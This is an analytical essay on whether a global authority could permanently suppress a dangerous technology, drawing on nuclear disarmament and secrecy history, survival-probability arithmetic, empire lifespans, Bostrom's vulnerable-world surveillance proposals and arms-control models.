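If loss of skill only causes delay, someone who wanted a longer delay would have to remove other things as well. Ritchie treats a nuclear arsenal as the product of a large system that people must maintain by recruiting staff, renewing factories, writing manuals and persuading politicians to pay. He divides the system into materials (including factories and tools), competencies, institutions and meanings (shared beliefs about what the weapons are for). Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the connections between these parts break, and harder still as the parts themselves disappear.

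A state can disarm to different degrees. It could dismantle its warheads but keep the components, and might then be able to rearm quickly. It could also close the factories, disperse the staff and let its suppliers turn to other work. Ritchie would extend the scale to include limits on civilian nuclear power, since a country with reactors and nuclear engineers has a head start on building weapons. South Africa has not gone that far, because it dismantled its weapons in the early 1990s but kept its nuclear energy industry. People want reactors for reasons other than weapons, as they do the glass in Bostrom's story.

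He illustrates the idea with the United States after the Cold War, where part of the system decayed although the government wanted to keep its nuclear weapons. One plant's closure ended production of a type of warhead, and officials estimated that moving the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least twelve years. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear policy, and ambitious officers chose other careers.

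The ability to test nuclear weapons decayed even though the government had plans to preserve it. A 1993 presidential directive required the laboratories to be able to test within two to three years of an order. They held exercises and kept a list of retired staff to call on. But a 2021 Johns Hopkins University study concluded that the country would struggle to meet the timetable, because the test teams had long since dispersed and much of the equipment was out of use. A retired Los Alamos manager thought testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed."

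Ritchie concludes that a disarmed state would find it very hard to stay ready to rearm quickly. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a ceiling to last, but his evidence comes from a country that remained heavily armed and stepped in when the decline became worrying. He also accepts that no method can guarantee irreversibility. A state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and cost, could probably rearm.

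### When silence gives the secret away

Secrecy is a different strategy, in which people who have the knowledge try to keep it from everyone else. Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's thought experiment, actually tried this with nuclear fission. In early 1939 he asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to withhold results relevant to a chain reaction, but Joliot-Curie published them. In 1940, American physicists set up a voluntary system in which journals sent papers on uranium to a committee, and authors agreed to delay publishing the sensitive ones.

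Withholding research probably had some effect on the German nuclear project. Enrico Fermi withheld measurements indicating that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the German project had many other problems.

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library in early 1942 to see whether anyone had responded to his research on fission. He found that American and British physicists had almost stopped publishing on the subject, and guessed from their silence that they were working on it in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

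Mackenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet intelligence had known about Western research on the bomb since September 1941, so Flerov's letter was not the only warning. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima, which no censor could have hidden. But Flerov had worked out the most important fact without a spy. Specialists can easily notice when a busy field suddenly stops publishing, and they are the people most able to act on it.

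In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced together his conjectures without access to secrets. The attempt eventually failed, and by MacKenzie and Spinardi's account it backfired. It drew attention to the article, in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, and made collecting such information a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because somebody had declassified it by mistake.

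By trying to suppress the article, the government inevitably showed readers that it was worth having. Yet nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the case. To build one, a country would first need a working atomic bomb, which requires fissile material and practical skill.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

Some dangerous knowledge can be used without rare materials. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, and anyone with a full account of them would need computers and programming skill to exploit them.

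Two days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

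In their statement, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when, but they didn't announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that they would not publish their methods. Anthropic had been more open earlier in the year, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks that AI had found on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

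The December findings are unlikely to stay secret for long. Two companies had already made such discoveries separately, and VandeHei wrote that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside America are doing research too. But secrecy may not need to last long, because the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has switched, the secret will be much less dangerous, although old messages that someone has recorded could still be at risk.

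To get people to switch, the government and the companies had to say publicly that the weaknesses existed. That gave other researchers a good reason to look for them, much as Hiroshima had shown every government that a bomb was possible.

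## How reliable would repeated suppression have to be?

If knowledge of a dangerous technology usually survives in some form, people will keep trying to rebuild it. To have a good chance of preventing its return for a thousand years, an enforcing authority would have to stop well over 99 per cent of attempts, even if attempts were rare. Nobody has measured how often a society would try to regain a forbidden technology, or how many attempts an authority would miss, so the figures below for both are illustrative.

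### One miss is enough

An attempt here means any effort that would reach the threshold if nobody stopped it, so every attempt the authority misses is a breach. If the authority misses each attempt with probability *m*, independently of the others, its chance of stopping *n* attempts in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*.

If attempts come at random, at an average rate of *a* per year, the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that the ceiling fails, given that it has not failed yet) is *a* × *m*. Multiplying together the chances of getting through many short periods gives the chance of getting through *T* years:

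**chance of no breach = e^(−amT)**

If someone tries to regain the technology once a decade, there will be about 100 attempts in a thousand years. An authority with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt has only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all.

| Share of attempts stopped | Holds for 100 years | Holds for 1,000 years | Holds for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically nil |
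| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To hold a ceiling for ten times as long at the same odds, the authority has to cut its misses to a tenth.

A ceiling with a constant hazard rate has a half-life, because its chance of surviving falls along the same curve as radioactive decay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In that model, the tasks a system completes 80 per cent of the time are only about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Similarly, if there is one attempt a decade and 1 per cent of attempts are missed, a ceiling has a 50 per cent chance of lasting 693 years, an 80 per cent chance of lasting 223 years and a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10 years.

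Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses nearly the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last if *E* people or groups could each destroy it. If each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year, the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. Sotos puts *E* at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For an imagined genetic weapon, he puts it at about 180,000, counting everyone who wrote or co-wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

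For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each of the two leaders would need a yearly chance of using the weapon below about one in 2,900. For each of the 180,000 scientists, that chance would have to be below about one in 260 million. How reliable an authority must be therefore depends heavily on how many people are able to try, and almost everybody would be able to make Bostrom's imaginary bomb of metal and glass.

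### When the technology gets easier

The number of attempts may grow as general progress makes the forbidden technology cheaper, as it has for training AI models. If attempts start at *a* per year and grow at a rate *g* per year, the expected number in *T* years is *a*(e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. Starting from one attempt a decade, growth of 2 per cent a year produces about 268 attempts in 200 years, compared with 20 if there is no growth. If the authority misses 1 per cent of attempts, this growth reduces its chance of stopping them all for 200 years from 82 per cent to 7 per cent. To restore the 82 per cent chance, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 1,340.

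Sotos finds a similar effect. If the number of people able to end civilisation grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190. He also warns that assuming steady growth gives nonsensical results over long periods. With 2 per cent annual growth, the example above would produce more than two billion attempts in a thousand years. Even if attempts levelled off after 200 years, there would by then be more than five a year, and an authority that missed 1 per cent of them would suffer a breach within 18 years on average.

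### Resets as cycles

An authority could reduce the number of attempts again by destroying the industry that had made them easy. Suppose it lets a society develop but destroys its industry each time it nears the threshold. Suppose also that each cycle of development takes 300 years, and that the authority acts too late in 5 per cent of cycles.

The average wait for a breach is then 20 climbs, or 6,000 years, but a few very long runs pull that average up. The chance of a breach is 5 per cent on the first climb, about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10) within ten climbs, or 3,000 years, and just over 50 per cent within fourteen.

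Slow recovery lengthens these waits but doesn't make suppression more likely to succeed in any one recovery. Rodriguez's central range for the average time industry would take to return was 100 to 3,700 years. At that rate, 20 recoveries would take 2,000 to 74,000 years.

The chance of a breach might also change from one climb to the next. If resource depletion cut it by a fifth each time, from 5 per cent to 4 per cent to 3.2 per cent, there would be a 78 per cent chance that no breach ever happened. But survivors might inherit books, machines and memories of what nearly worked. If the chance started at 5 per cent and rose by a tenth each time instead, there would be a 57 per cent chance of a breach within ten climbs.

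Published models of repeated collapse don't estimate the chance that suppression fails during each recovery, which is the number that matters most here. Bostrom gives no figures for the chance of escaping an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Sotos gives figures, but his model ends at the first catastrophe, so it doesn't cover recovery or later attempts.

Blanco and colleagues do model recovery. Their simulated societies can run out of resources, and they also face a fixed yearly chance of a disaster that causes collapse. In a future called "Transhumanism", that chance is one in 2,000. The formula above gives a 61 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for the millennium, and roughly two-thirds of the simulated runs avoided collapse. In "Sword of Damocles", the chance is one in 200, and the first collapse came after about 200 years on average.

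When the modellers varied their settings, the rate of disasters mattered most in "Sword of Damocles". In the other futures that were prone to collapse, the outcome depended more on how fast a society used its resources and how much it recovered afterwards. But the model doesn't include anyone trying to suppress the society. A model of repeated suppression would need an authority that might fail to respond, and a risk of breach that rises as the society approaches the threshold.

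### The authority's own lifespan

The calculations so far assume that the authority lasts for ever. Empires, the nearest historical comparison, usually don't last nearly long enough. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that Samuel Arbesman's 2011 analysis of 41 ancient empires found a mean lifespan of 220 years and a distribution that fits a constant hazard rate. On those figures, an old empire is as likely to fall in a given year as a young one, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−1000/220), or about 1 per cent.

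Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. That raises the chance of lasting a millennium to 3.5 per cent, which would be about six of the 168. The five longest-lived empires in the data each lasted at least a millennium.

The formula fits the longest-lived empires less well. By the database's dates, Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Pandyan dynasty of south India each lasted about 2,000 years, but the formula predicts only about 0.2 empires of that age. These lifespans depend heavily on where historians decide one state ends and another begins. The database treats the Byzantine Empire as a single long-lived state, for example, but counts every Chinese dynasty separately.

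Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied 324 premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Human ageing is harsher, with a person's risk of dying doubling about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Scheffer's team left out states after 1800, partly because many still exist. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), they also thought that modern states behave in a fundamentally different way, which is a reason not to rely too much on any of these figures.

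Young states may look safe because of gaps in the records. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left no trace. Scheffer's team used two databases, one of which mostly sampled history once a century and so could easily miss short-lived states. Wand assumed that the true risk of collapse was constant and that longer-lived states were more likely to get into the records. His model fitted one database about as well as Scheffer's did and the other slightly less well.

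Other studies disagree too. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found a constant risk among agrarian civilisations. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political regimes last, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, lower in the middle and high again later.

For a ceiling meant to last a thousand years, it makes little difference whether the risk is constant or follows Scheffer's pattern, because in his pattern the risk also becomes constant after two centuries. The pattern matters more for a ceiling meant to last 50 years, because a new authority would be at its safest if Scheffer is right and at its most fragile if it followed the pattern in *Cliophysics*.

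Greater size may not help a state last. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of Old World history in which very large states didn't last correspondingly longer. Most states in the model ended when a neighbour annexed them, but all the largest empires collapsed from internal crises. A world government would have no neighbours to annex it, but it could still collapse from an internal crisis.

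The ceiling ends if the authority misses an attempt to regain the technology or if the authority itself collapses. If these two failures are independent, their hazard rates add. One attempt a decade, with 1 per cent missed, gives a rate of 0.001 a year. An authority with Arbesman's average lifespan of 220 years adds about 0.0045 a year. At the combined rate, the ceiling would last about 180 years on average and have a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a millennium. The risk of collapse makes up more than four-fifths of that rate. Even an authority that never missed an attempt would need an average lifespan of about 9,500 years to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, which is more than thirty times the average in Ciliberti's data.

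This is too pessimistic if a successor resumes suppression. The fall of an authority isn't itself a breach, and a society that was far below the threshold might need centuries to reach it. Suppose that nine times out of ten a new authority resumes suppression in time. The average wait for a breach then rises from 220 to 2,200 years, and the chance of avoiding one for a millennium rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. Success depends more on the survival of the policy, and perhaps the equipment, than on the survival of any particular government. We can't infer how often such a policy would survive from historians' dates for the ends of empires.

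### Could a ceiling hold for ever?

If the hazard rate is constant, however small, the ceiling is certain to fail eventually. It has some chance of lasting for ever only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. If that total is *H*, the chance of never failing is e^(−*H*).

Suppose the hazard rate starts at one in 1,000 per year and halves every century. The total hazard over all future years is about 0.144, which gives an 87 per cent chance that the ceiling never fails. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) converts such totals into "years at risk". If each year's risk is about 60 per cent of the previous year's, for example, all future risk adds up to two and a half years at the starting level.

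A slower decline in risk may not be enough to make a ceiling last forever. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that the total risk over all time is finite only if the risk falls faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed. Suppose a ceiling has stood for 100 years and has a hazard rate of one in 1,000 per year, which halves each time the ceiling's age doubles. This is a 1/*t* decline, so the ceiling is certain to fail eventually. But it has a 63 per cent chance of reaching year 10,000, which might satisfy someone who only needed it to last that long, and an even chance of reaching about year 102,000.

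Under repeated suppression, the hazard rate depends on how many attempts are made and what share of them the authority misses, both of which can change over time. In the next table, attempts start at one a decade and grow by 2 per cent a year, and the authority initially misses 1 per cent of them.

| Yearly fall in the share missed | Holds for 200 years | Holds for 1,000 years | Holds for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
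| None | 7% | practically nil | nil |
| 1% | 53% | practically nil | nil |
| 2% | 82% | 37% | nil |
| 3% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

A difference of one percentage point separates certain failure from a 90 per cent chance of permanent success. But to achieve the result in the last row, an authority could miss only one attempt in 40,000 after two centuries and about one in a thousand trillion after ten centuries. No real organisation could do that. If permanent suppression is possible at all, it would have to work by stopping the number of attempts from growing.

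Suppression could involve freezing technology more broadly, but a freeze might also keep the danger at a constant level. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that stagnation isn't safe where a risky technology already exists. Further development can produce protective technology sooner and make society rich enough to spend more on safety, so the rate of growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. The paper is about catastrophe in general, but an authority that applied the freeze to itself would have the same problem, because its detection methods would stop improving too.

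Backups can also make the hazard rate fall. If *N* authorities could each do the whole job, and each has an independent chance μ of failing in a given period, the chance that all of them fail in the same period is μ^*N*. Sandberg and Armstrong show that *N* needs to grow only with the logarithm of time, provided that surviving authorities replace those that fail. If each authority had an even chance of failing in any century, one sufficient schedule would have 17 authorities after a thousand centuries and 34 after a million.

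They add that in practice the main danger would be something that destroys all the copies at once. If this has a constant yearly chance ε of happening, the chance of lasting *n* years is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, however many copies there are. Several authorities with the same training, suppliers and beliefs could all lose interest in the same generation. Each extra authority could also decide to build the forbidden technology itself.

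### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but people choose when to rebel. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model factions that weigh the cost of rebellion against what they could gain. In their model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless to the state, but it can cause a sudden collapse once political inequality has built up. They predict that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Years without a rebellion may therefore be poor evidence about whether an authority will face one later.

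The timing of attempts could matter more than the average rate of misses. An authority might miss 0.5 per cent of attempts in normal times and 20 per cent during a crisis, and be in crisis 2 per cent of the time. If attempts come at random, it misses about 0.9 per cent overall and has a 41 per cent chance of stopping 100 in a row. If half the rebels wait for a crisis, it has practically no chance of stopping all 100.

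Grouping attempts together can also help the authority. If the 100 attempts came in ten batches of ten, and the authority either caught or missed each batch as a whole, a 1 per cent miss rate per batch would give it a 90 per cent chance of catching every attempt, compared with 37 per cent if the attempts were independent.

Rebels may also learn from earlier failures. If the authority misses 1 per cent of attempts at first, and that rate rises by a fiftieth of its value with every attempt, it reaches about 7 per cent after 100 attempts. The chance of stopping all 100 is then 4 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the rate stays at 1 per cent. The authority learns too, so which side gains depends on which learns more from each failure. An authority that destroys a project early and keeps its own methods secret leaves the next group less to learn from.

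Perhaps the hardest problem is that the authority wouldn't know its own miss rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, but the chance of stopping every one of 100 attempts is 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the rate were known to be 1 per cent. The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it averages a 90 per cent chance of success at the lower miss rate and a 15 per cent chance at the higher one.

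An authority would learn its reliability only slowly from experience. If it had stopped 100 attempts out of 100, it could be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate was below about 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take 30,000 years at one attempt a decade. Its record may also overstate its reliability, because a project that it overlooked and that then failed for its own reasons would never be counted, much as short-lived states drop out of Wand's databases.

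A long run of success should still raise confidence. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) describes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected future life of something that doesn't perish naturally, such as a technology, grows in proportion to its age. Something similar follows if the authority starts by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After stopping all of the first *n* attempts, its chance of stopping the next *k* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). After 100 successes, it would have a 91 per cent chance of stopping the next ten attempts, but only about an even chance of stopping the next hundred.

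## What would an enforcing authority have to be able to do?

To stop nearly every attempt for centuries, an enforcing authority would need powers that no government has ever had over the whole world. It would have six tasks, and failing at any one could let the dangerous technology return.

| Task | What happens if the authority can't do it |
|---|---|
| Define the threshold and its precursors | People reach the threshold by a route that nobody thought to ban |
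| See attempts everywhere | Attempts succeed in secret |
| Tell attempts from lawful work | False alarms swamp the authority, or it has to ban ordinary activities |
| Act before an attempt succeeds | It can only punish people who already have the technology |
| Leave no sanctuary | Attempts move to places outside its control |
| Keep its own means of enforcement through any reset | Nobody is left to stop the next attempt |

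Bostrom discusses several of these powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, although he is mainly concerned with surviving a dangerous discovery, not stopping people from regaining one. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

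The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

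Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a world vulnerable to such a technology, which are to restrict technological development, change people's motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, or create effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. For example, halving the number of people who would cause mass destruction if they could might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, so devastation might take one such person or thousands, and halving their number would prevent it only if too few remained to cause it. Policing would deal with individuals and global governance with states, and some dangers would require both.

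A technological ceiling is a restriction on development, but an authority that imposed one on unwilling people would also need the policing and the global governance. Its job might be harder than that of Bostrom's police, who are meant to prevent acts that almost everyone opposes, such as destroying a city. A ceiling could forbid something that millions of people want for its peaceful benefits, and the authority would then face more attempts and get less help from the public.

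### Deciding what to ban

Ćirković wants a map of all possible technologies and compares making one to repairing a car. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic needs to know only which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. He also borrows an idea from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which "tech locks" keep each community at its chosen level of technology. One community, for example, can cross-breed maize but can't splice genes. The locks work only because their makers have a complete map of human technologies and what each one depends on.

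One objection is that the real map would be too complicated to draw. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. His example is Auguste Comte, who said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. But Comte's mistake doesn't show that this map is feasible. The authority would also need to know about routes that nobody has yet tried, whereas a mechanic can learn from cars that have already broken down. And a good map would be dangerous to own, since anyone who stole it would have a guide to every route. Bostrom warns more generally that studying a risk can create hazardous information.

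Enforcing even a well-defined threshold may require a very broad ban if the precursors are ordinary goods. In the easy nukes story, the authorities have to confiscate glass and batteries and also punish people for owning equipment that could make them, so the ban on one weapon extends to much of ordinary manufacturing.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022) argues that broad bans can also do harm, because they may block research that would have protected people and they have the most effect on those who obey the law. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as General Electric and Hitachi would probably comply, while North Korea might not. The ban could therefore hold back peaceful uses more than dangerous ones. But peaceful work can also contribute to a weapons programme. Carrigan found that many scientists in successful nuclear programmes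 had trained in foreign civilian laboratories, so closing those laboratories could slow down countries that ignored the ban.

### Watching everyone

When the precursors are widely available, the authority has to watch people instead of materials. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment, the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer system. AI software looks for suspicious activity and reports it to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain or send an inspector, police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

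Bostrom says the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 a person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 is a price he supposes technology might reach, not an estimate of the current cost. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose and says the details are only illustrative. He thinks the danger of easily made weapons is a reason to want such powers, but he doesn't decide whether that reason outweighs the objections.

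A cheaper version would put tags only on people who gave particular cause for concern, but that would work only if the authority already knew whom to suspect.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting to build the forbidden technology, and that the authority's detection system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It would flag about 8 million innocent people. Even if it also caught all 800 plotters, only about one in every 10,000 people it flagged would be guilty.

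Bostrom thinks that once easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The system in this example would lock up 10,000. To reduce that to a hundred, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 100,000. Even at that rate, 80,000 innocent people would go to prison.

If a second check had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, only about 8,000 innocent people would fail both. But if each check caught 99 per cent of plotters, about 16 of the 800 would pass at least one and be missed. Even if the whole system caught 99.9 per cent of plotters, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one got through. The checks' mistakes may also not be independent, since a chemist whose harmless work looks suspicious to software may look suspicious to an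 officer too.

The harm done by false alarms depends on how the authority responds to them. If the system produced 8 million a day and each took ten minutes to resolve, about 167,000 officers could deal with them in eight-hour shifts. A short conversation is much less harmful than an arrest, but it also warns a real plotter. An authority that must not miss anyone will be tempted to arrest people early and on weak evidence. One extreme measure that Bostrom says states might try is locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city.

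Such measures might also create plotters. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation, and that fighting totalitarianism would therefore make the world safer. We can't estimate the size of the effect from a novel. But if repression doubled the number of attempts, the authority would have to halve its miss rate to keep the risk of a breach the same.

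### Telling attempts from lawful work

Watching people is of little use if forbidden work looks just like permitted work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. They asked how easily an observer could distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the rest of the economy used each technology. Wide use matters because inspectors who examine the technology are likely to learn other secrets too.

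| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970: the best prospects for control | Warships and aircraft: control is possible if inspections are limited |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: control is possible with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: control almost always fails |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Inspectors would have to look very closely to find a violation, and states won't allow that because the inspectors would see too much else. Reactors and enrichment plants can serve civilian or military purposes, but nuclear technology escapes the dead zone because it is isolated from most other industry, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

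A technology can also become easier or harder to police over time. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because military rockets were too hard to tell from civilian ones. By the 1970s, military missiles were kept in underground silos while civilian rockets stood on launch pads above ground, which made agreements easier. Space technology became harder to police, because satellites, which at first had only a few specialised uses, became common and hard to distinguish from weapons. An authority that meant to rule for centuries couldn't assume that it would always be able to police a technology it could police today.

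The study left out manufacturing methods, components such as microprocessors, and other supporting technologies. Vaynman and Volpe expected most of these to be widely used and hard to distinguish. They point out that states have had little reason to limit them, so the lack of treaties doesn't prove that control would fail. But precursors are often components and manufacturing methods, and an authority that wanted to cap AI by monitoring computer chips would have to deal with chips being widely used and hard to distinguish.

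### Getting there in time

An authority must also find an attempt early enough to stop it. Suppose inspectors visit a workshop at random, once a year on average, and always recognise forbidden work. If the work takes three months, they have a 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 per cent, chance of arriving before it is finished. For a 99.9 per cent chance, they would have to come about 28 times a year. If the work takes two weeks, they would have to come about 180 times a year, or roughly every other day. Visits at fixed intervals could be less frequent, but people who knew the timetable could hide the work before each visit.

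If progress in other fields makes the forbidden technology quicker to build, the authority will need more inspections even if the number of attempts stays the same. Continuous surveillance avoids this timing problem, but nobody could set it up quickly. Bostrom thinks a world facing a sudden discovery might have only hours or days to respond, so the system would have to exist beforehand. One option is to build it early and leave most of it switched off. An authority guarding against a technology's return has more warning because it knows what to look for, but it would still need the system in place before recovery got close to the threshold.

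### Leaving no sanctuary

Bostrom argues that if one person could kill billions with a germ weapon, it would be unacceptable for any state to lack the necessary controls, even one whose constitution protected privacy. He compares a country without these controls to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that attempts come once a decade, that 5 per cent of them take place in a country the authority can't enter, and that the authority stops all the others. The ceiling would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The chance would be even lower if plotters chose to move to that country.

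A dominant power could force every state to submit. Otherwise, states would have to agree to inspection, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they often refuse. In their model, one state may arm in secret, while another offers it a reward for not doing so and watches for cheating. In each period, a secret attempt has a chance λ of succeeding. If it doesn't succeed, monitoring has a chance τ of revealing it. The reward for staying honest is worth *S*, a successful cheat would gain *G*, and each attempt costs *k*. Leaving out the discount on later benefits, the deal deters cheating if

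**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k***

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The cheat loses the reward either way, because new weapons become visible once the attempt succeeds. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost.

If *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1 (invented values), monitoring needs at least a 22 per cent chance of revealing an attempt that has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, monitoring needs about a 63 per cent chance of revealing the attempt. A technological ceiling is also a total ban, which requires closer monitoring than a limit of, say, a hundred nuclear weapons, because a secret weapon makes more difference when nobody else has one.

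Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where a country's defences are weak, and the other side could use that knowledge to attack. If inspectors could see only the forbidden weapons, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But if monitoring has to reach 63 per cent to deter cheating, and anything above 50 per cent would make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. The problem is worse for secretive governments and for weapons that people can make on ordinary military bases. For example, inspectors could check a ban on producing plutonium at a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning it into bombs might mean searching bases all over the country.

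Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in Iraq's resistance to inspectors after 1991, in arms talks between the world wars, and throughout the Cold War. In the interwar talks, Britain opposed inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The arms races of the world-war eras and the Cold War, together with Iraq's, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem is therefore widespread, though it did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

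According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can enable arms control. But an authority that relied on consent would need states to keep agreeing long after that uncertainty had passed.

### The enforcer's exemption

A state that fears attack might accept inspection if the authority could protect it from its rivals. The authority would need to be stronger than any of them, and it would usually have to keep the forbidden technology or something more powerful (the enforcer's exemption). In the easy nukes story, Bostrom allows for a few heavily guarded military depots that still have glass, metal and batteries. Elsewhere he suggests that a global authority could keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to build its own.

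Resets make it harder for the authority to avoid exempting itself. If a reset destroyed its satellites, computers and weapons along with everyone else's, the authority couldn't stop the recovery that followed. It would have to protect this equipment, the factories that supply spare parts for it, and the people who know how to use it. It would also need experts who could recognise an attempt to regain the technology, and many of them would know enough to help one succeed.

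Someone could steal or misuse whatever the authority keeps. If there is one attempt a decade to regain the technology and the authority misses 1 per cent of attempts, a ceiling has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the technology escapes from the authority itself, the chance of lasting that long falls to 14 per cent. Brewer (2022), in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that if surveillance blocked every other way of causing a catastrophe, people who wanted one would try to get jobs running the surveillance.

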